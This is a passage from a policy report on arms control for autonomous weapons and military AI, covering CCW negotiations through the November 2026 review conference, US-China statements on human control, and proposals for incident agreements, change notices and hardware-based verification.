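This is a strong argument for shortening the review of interceptors, radio changes and other updates that put few bystanders at risk. It is much weaker for software that chooses which people or vehicles to attack, because the civilians near the front may be the defender's own. The laws of war also apply equally to the attacker and the defender, and Article 36 contains no exception for emergencies. The United States has a weaker case for shortening review, because it set its 30-day rule seven weeks before the war with Iran, when no enemy was attacking its cities.

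## 2014 to 2026: attempts to limit weapons that keep changing

In May 2014 diplomats in Geneva held the first talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers, among other things. Twelve years later, its 128 member states still haven't agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The main reason is that some of the countries that build the most advanced weapons don't want new limits. But it is also hard to write rules for a weapon that changes every few weeks, and harder still to check that a rival obeys them.

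### Why software is hard to limit

Cold War treaties mostly limited things that inspectors could count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

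No instrument does this for software. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016) points out that a weapon's autonomy may depend only on a software switch, which an army can turn back on after an inspection.

Limiting the number of weapons doesn't help much either. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and the limit worked because neither country could build many more quickly or in secret. But an army can copy a targeting program to thousands of drones within days. Banning a weapon by name fails for a similar reason. If a treaty banned the Russian V2U drone, Russia could load its software onto a different drone.

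A definition based on function lasts longer, because a new airframe does not take a weapon outside it. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has chosen this approach. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft, covers any combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. But a software update can bring a drone within this definition overnight, and other countries may never find out.

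### Bans, rules on use and protected targets

Governments could ban a type of weapon, regulate how armies use it, or put certain targets off limits. A ban works best when the weapon is easy to recognise and armies don't value it highly. In 1995 CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had come to rely on them. Sauer considers this only a limited precedent, because autonomy is far more useful to armies, and because civilian companies are developing much of the same technology.

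Rules on use can apply to every version of a weapon. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. It also recommends limits on where, for how long and against which targets armies may use other autonomous weapons. Sauer mentions a simpler option, letting autonomous weapons attack only equipment. An interceptor drone that hunts Shahed drones could probably comply with either approach.

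Compliance with rules on human control depends on whether the operators inside a command post made a real decision, and an outside observer usually can't tell whether they did.

A ban on attacking certain targets still applies when the attacker's software changes. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and in 1992 they began to exchange lists of them every January. Nuclear powers could make a similar promise about missile silos, early-warning radars and nuclear command posts. They could easily detect a violation, since an attack on a silo is hard to hide.

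But no government would list its mobile launchers or submarines, which are safe only while they stay hidden. A country may also refuse to spare nuclear-capable weapons that are attacking it. Ukraine would hardly have promised to spare Russia's bombers while they were firing missiles at its cities. And a government could prepare an attack in secret and break its promise on the first day of a war. A list of protected targets would therefore do more to prevent accidental attacks than deliberate ones, because developers could program drones to avoid the listed sites.

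### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

CCW members held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then created the GGE, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. In 2019 members agreed on eleven principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

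In December 2021 the group failed to agree on any recommendations. In *From “constructive ambiguity” to unambiguous destruction*, Acheson (2021) blamed the countries developing the weapons. Much of the disagreement was about whether new rules should be binding. Documents collected by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, show that in 2022 the United States, Britain and four allies proposed "principles and good practices", while Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador and others wanted a binding treaty. In 2023, 14 governments submitted a complete draft protocol, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

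Support for new rules was much broader outside the consensus system. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But the Assembly cannot impose binding rules on its members.

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In a United Nations transcript, its chair says this concluded three years of intensive work that produced agreed elements for an "instrument", which can mean either a treaty or a voluntary document. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down.

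### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries that wanted a binding protocol, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a headline from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, slightly overstates the support, because Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one.

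The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons and blocked the agenda on the first day. China's position has been less clear. Its 2018 working paper described the weapons of concern as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch and that learn by themselves in ways people don't expect. A drone with a working abort command would not fit that description, so China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up much.

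Løvold, who supports a treaty, followed the drafting through the last night. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they were gone. Some of this account comes from delegates talking outside closed meetings, but Jurist also identifies Russia and the United States as the main opponents.

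The final decision allows the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Thöni's point is valid but minor. The 2021 mandate, quoted in a CCW document (2022), also used the word "elaborate", but only about "possible measures", so an agreement to draft an instrument is new. Either Russia or the United States can still block a binding result at the end. If each adaptation cycle takes six weeks, Russia and Ukraine could go through about 17 cycles before the group finishes.

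### The 2023 political declaration

The United States preferred voluntary norms and had already written some. In November 2023, it published the final text of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. A year later, nearly 60 countries had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

The declaration covers all military uses of AI, from weapons to office software. Governments that endorse it agree to train users to avoid automation bias, test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Under the declaration, the owner of a system that learns or updates continuously should also monitor it to make sure that critical safety features haven't got worse.

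These are sensible promises, but nobody checks whether governments keep them. Hegseth's order to deploy new commercial models within 30 days leaves little time for the testing that the United States promised. An earlier version of the declaration, from February 2023, also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage from the final text.

### What the United States and China put in writing

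In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' published accounts. The commitment covers only the final decision, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack, choose targets or advise the president. Neither country can inspect the other's command system.

In September 2026 Xi visited Washington, and the United States and China agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's written version of the agreement. The two match closely, but the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither version's sentence on the channel defines an incident, so the channel could be for failures of commercial models,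 incidents involving military drones, or both. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, "Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says"). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (November 2026, "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI"). The other accounts of the meeting given here come from Thorbecke (December 2026, "The AI arms race has a new front").

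| Meeting | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | |
| November 2026 | China's account: AI "always under human control" | Bessent: people involved in military decisions; Trump: "joint guardrails" |

Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. In the longer quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he first says that people should be involved in any military decision, then that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The second version would allow a drone to choose and attack a truck by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

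### An agreement on incidents

Since rivals can't see each other's software, they could agree on how their machines behave around each other. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed this in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their model was the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks near each other's ships. Neither navy had to give up any weapons, and officers from both met every year to go through complaints.

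An agreement on autonomous systems could set a minimum distance between drones and crewed ships and define a signal showing that a drone is operating by itself. Each side could report a malfunction through a military channel before the other mistook it for an attack.

Officers from both countries would check radar tracks and video. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched, and the United States released video from the drone. The video was useful evidence, and releasing it did not require revealing any of the drone's software.

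Officers would find it harder to establish why an autonomous drone had behaved dangerously, because its owner might have replaced the software several times before they met. The agreement should therefore require each side to keep a copy of the version involved. A government could still withhold the copy, or order a provocation and blame a fault. That excuse would become less believable with each use, and it would also mean admitting that the government's weapons were unreliable.

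This is the most practical proposal for limiting systems that keep changing, because it depends on behaviour both sides can observe. It would help most in peacetime encounters at sea or in the air and do little for two armies already at war.

### Notice of major changes

Governments could also warn each other before they field a weapon with an important new function. The Vienna Document already requires European countries to give 42 days' notice of large military exercises.

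For software, 42 days' notice is far too long. The French armed forces say countermeasures take six weeks on average, so if an army described a new guidance method 42 days before releasing it, the enemy might have an answer on the day of release. A notice would have to describe what a weapon may now do without explaining how. For instance, a government might announce that one of its drones can now choose its own targets, or continue an attack after losing its link.

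Defence officials in the other country would compare these notices with what they saw at exercises and learned from their intelligence services. They could sometimes catch a false notice, but they would probably miss a function that the army had installed but never used in public.

An army could also divide a major change into small updates, none of which required notice. Russia has done something similar with troop numbers. It declared 12,700 troops for its Zapad exercise in 2017, just under the 13,000 at which it would have had to invite observers, but Western governments believed the true number was much higher. The rule would work better if it applied to the total change since the last notice.

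### Technical verification

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a way to check the software itself. Each powerful AI chip would contain a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could confirm facts about how the chip was running without revealing everything else on it. On a drone, it might confirm that the software required a person's approval before an attack. A stricter version would also block software that broke the rule.

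An international body would supervise the factories, and each bloc of countries could keep its own staff there. If the blocs did not trust one another, each could make its own checking processor, and the chip would work only if the processors agreed. Inspectors would also take some finished chips apart. If they inspected one in every 1,000 this way, and someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of those chips. If someone had tampered with only 100, the chance would fall to about 10 percent.

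Aarne and Petrie call the use of this technology in weapons "quite speculative". The simplest way to cheat would be to replace the chip with an unrestricted one when a war began. An army could also connect a computer that approved every attack automatically, and the processor could not distinguish its approvals from a person's. Their scheme focuses on the most powerful chips, mainly those in data centres, whereas Ukrainian firms train small recognition models to run on cheap hardware.

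In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check individual attacks. Armies would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered, and give a treaty organisation a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. If another country later complained, inspectors could examine the record and check it against the code.

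This method suits weapons that change often, because each record belongs to one attack and stays valid after the next update. But an army could leave some attacks unrecorded, or record an approval that the operator gave without looking. The army would also have to trust inspectors with sensitive video. The method seems more useful for investigating a few disputed attacks than for monitoring a front where armies use thousands of drones a day.

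### Whether early limits prevent a race

Preventive arms control means limiting a weapon before armies have it. Sauer argued for it in 2016, when he thought only precursors of autonomous weapons existed. If nobody has a weapon, everybody can benefit from a verifiable ban, because no country has to spend money on the weapon or fear that a rival will get it first. Once armies depend on a weapon, they have a reason to oppose a ban. Sauer also thought willing countries could make progress outside the CCW, as they had with landmines and cluster munitions, and gradually make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere.

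The landmine treaty also provides evidence for the other side. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which had remained free to use mines. Supporters can fairly reply that the treaty reduced the use of mines for many years while its members felt safe, and that the United States hardly used them for decades although it had not joined.

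Sauer's argument also depends on other countries being able to verify the ban. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible, changes quickly and has many civilian uses. They also warn that inspections could reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. They still favour arms control, and suggest that countries begin by sharing information while researchers develop better ways to check software.

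The case for restraint depends partly on what a country loses if its rival cheats. Under heavy jamming, an army that gave up onboard targeting software while its enemy secretly kept it would be at a serious disadvantage. But a government that keeps a person in charge of launching nuclear weapons loses little if its rival does not, provided enough of its own missiles would survive a first strike. Armed forces have also barely begun to use AI in the nuclear domain, so a limit there could still come early.
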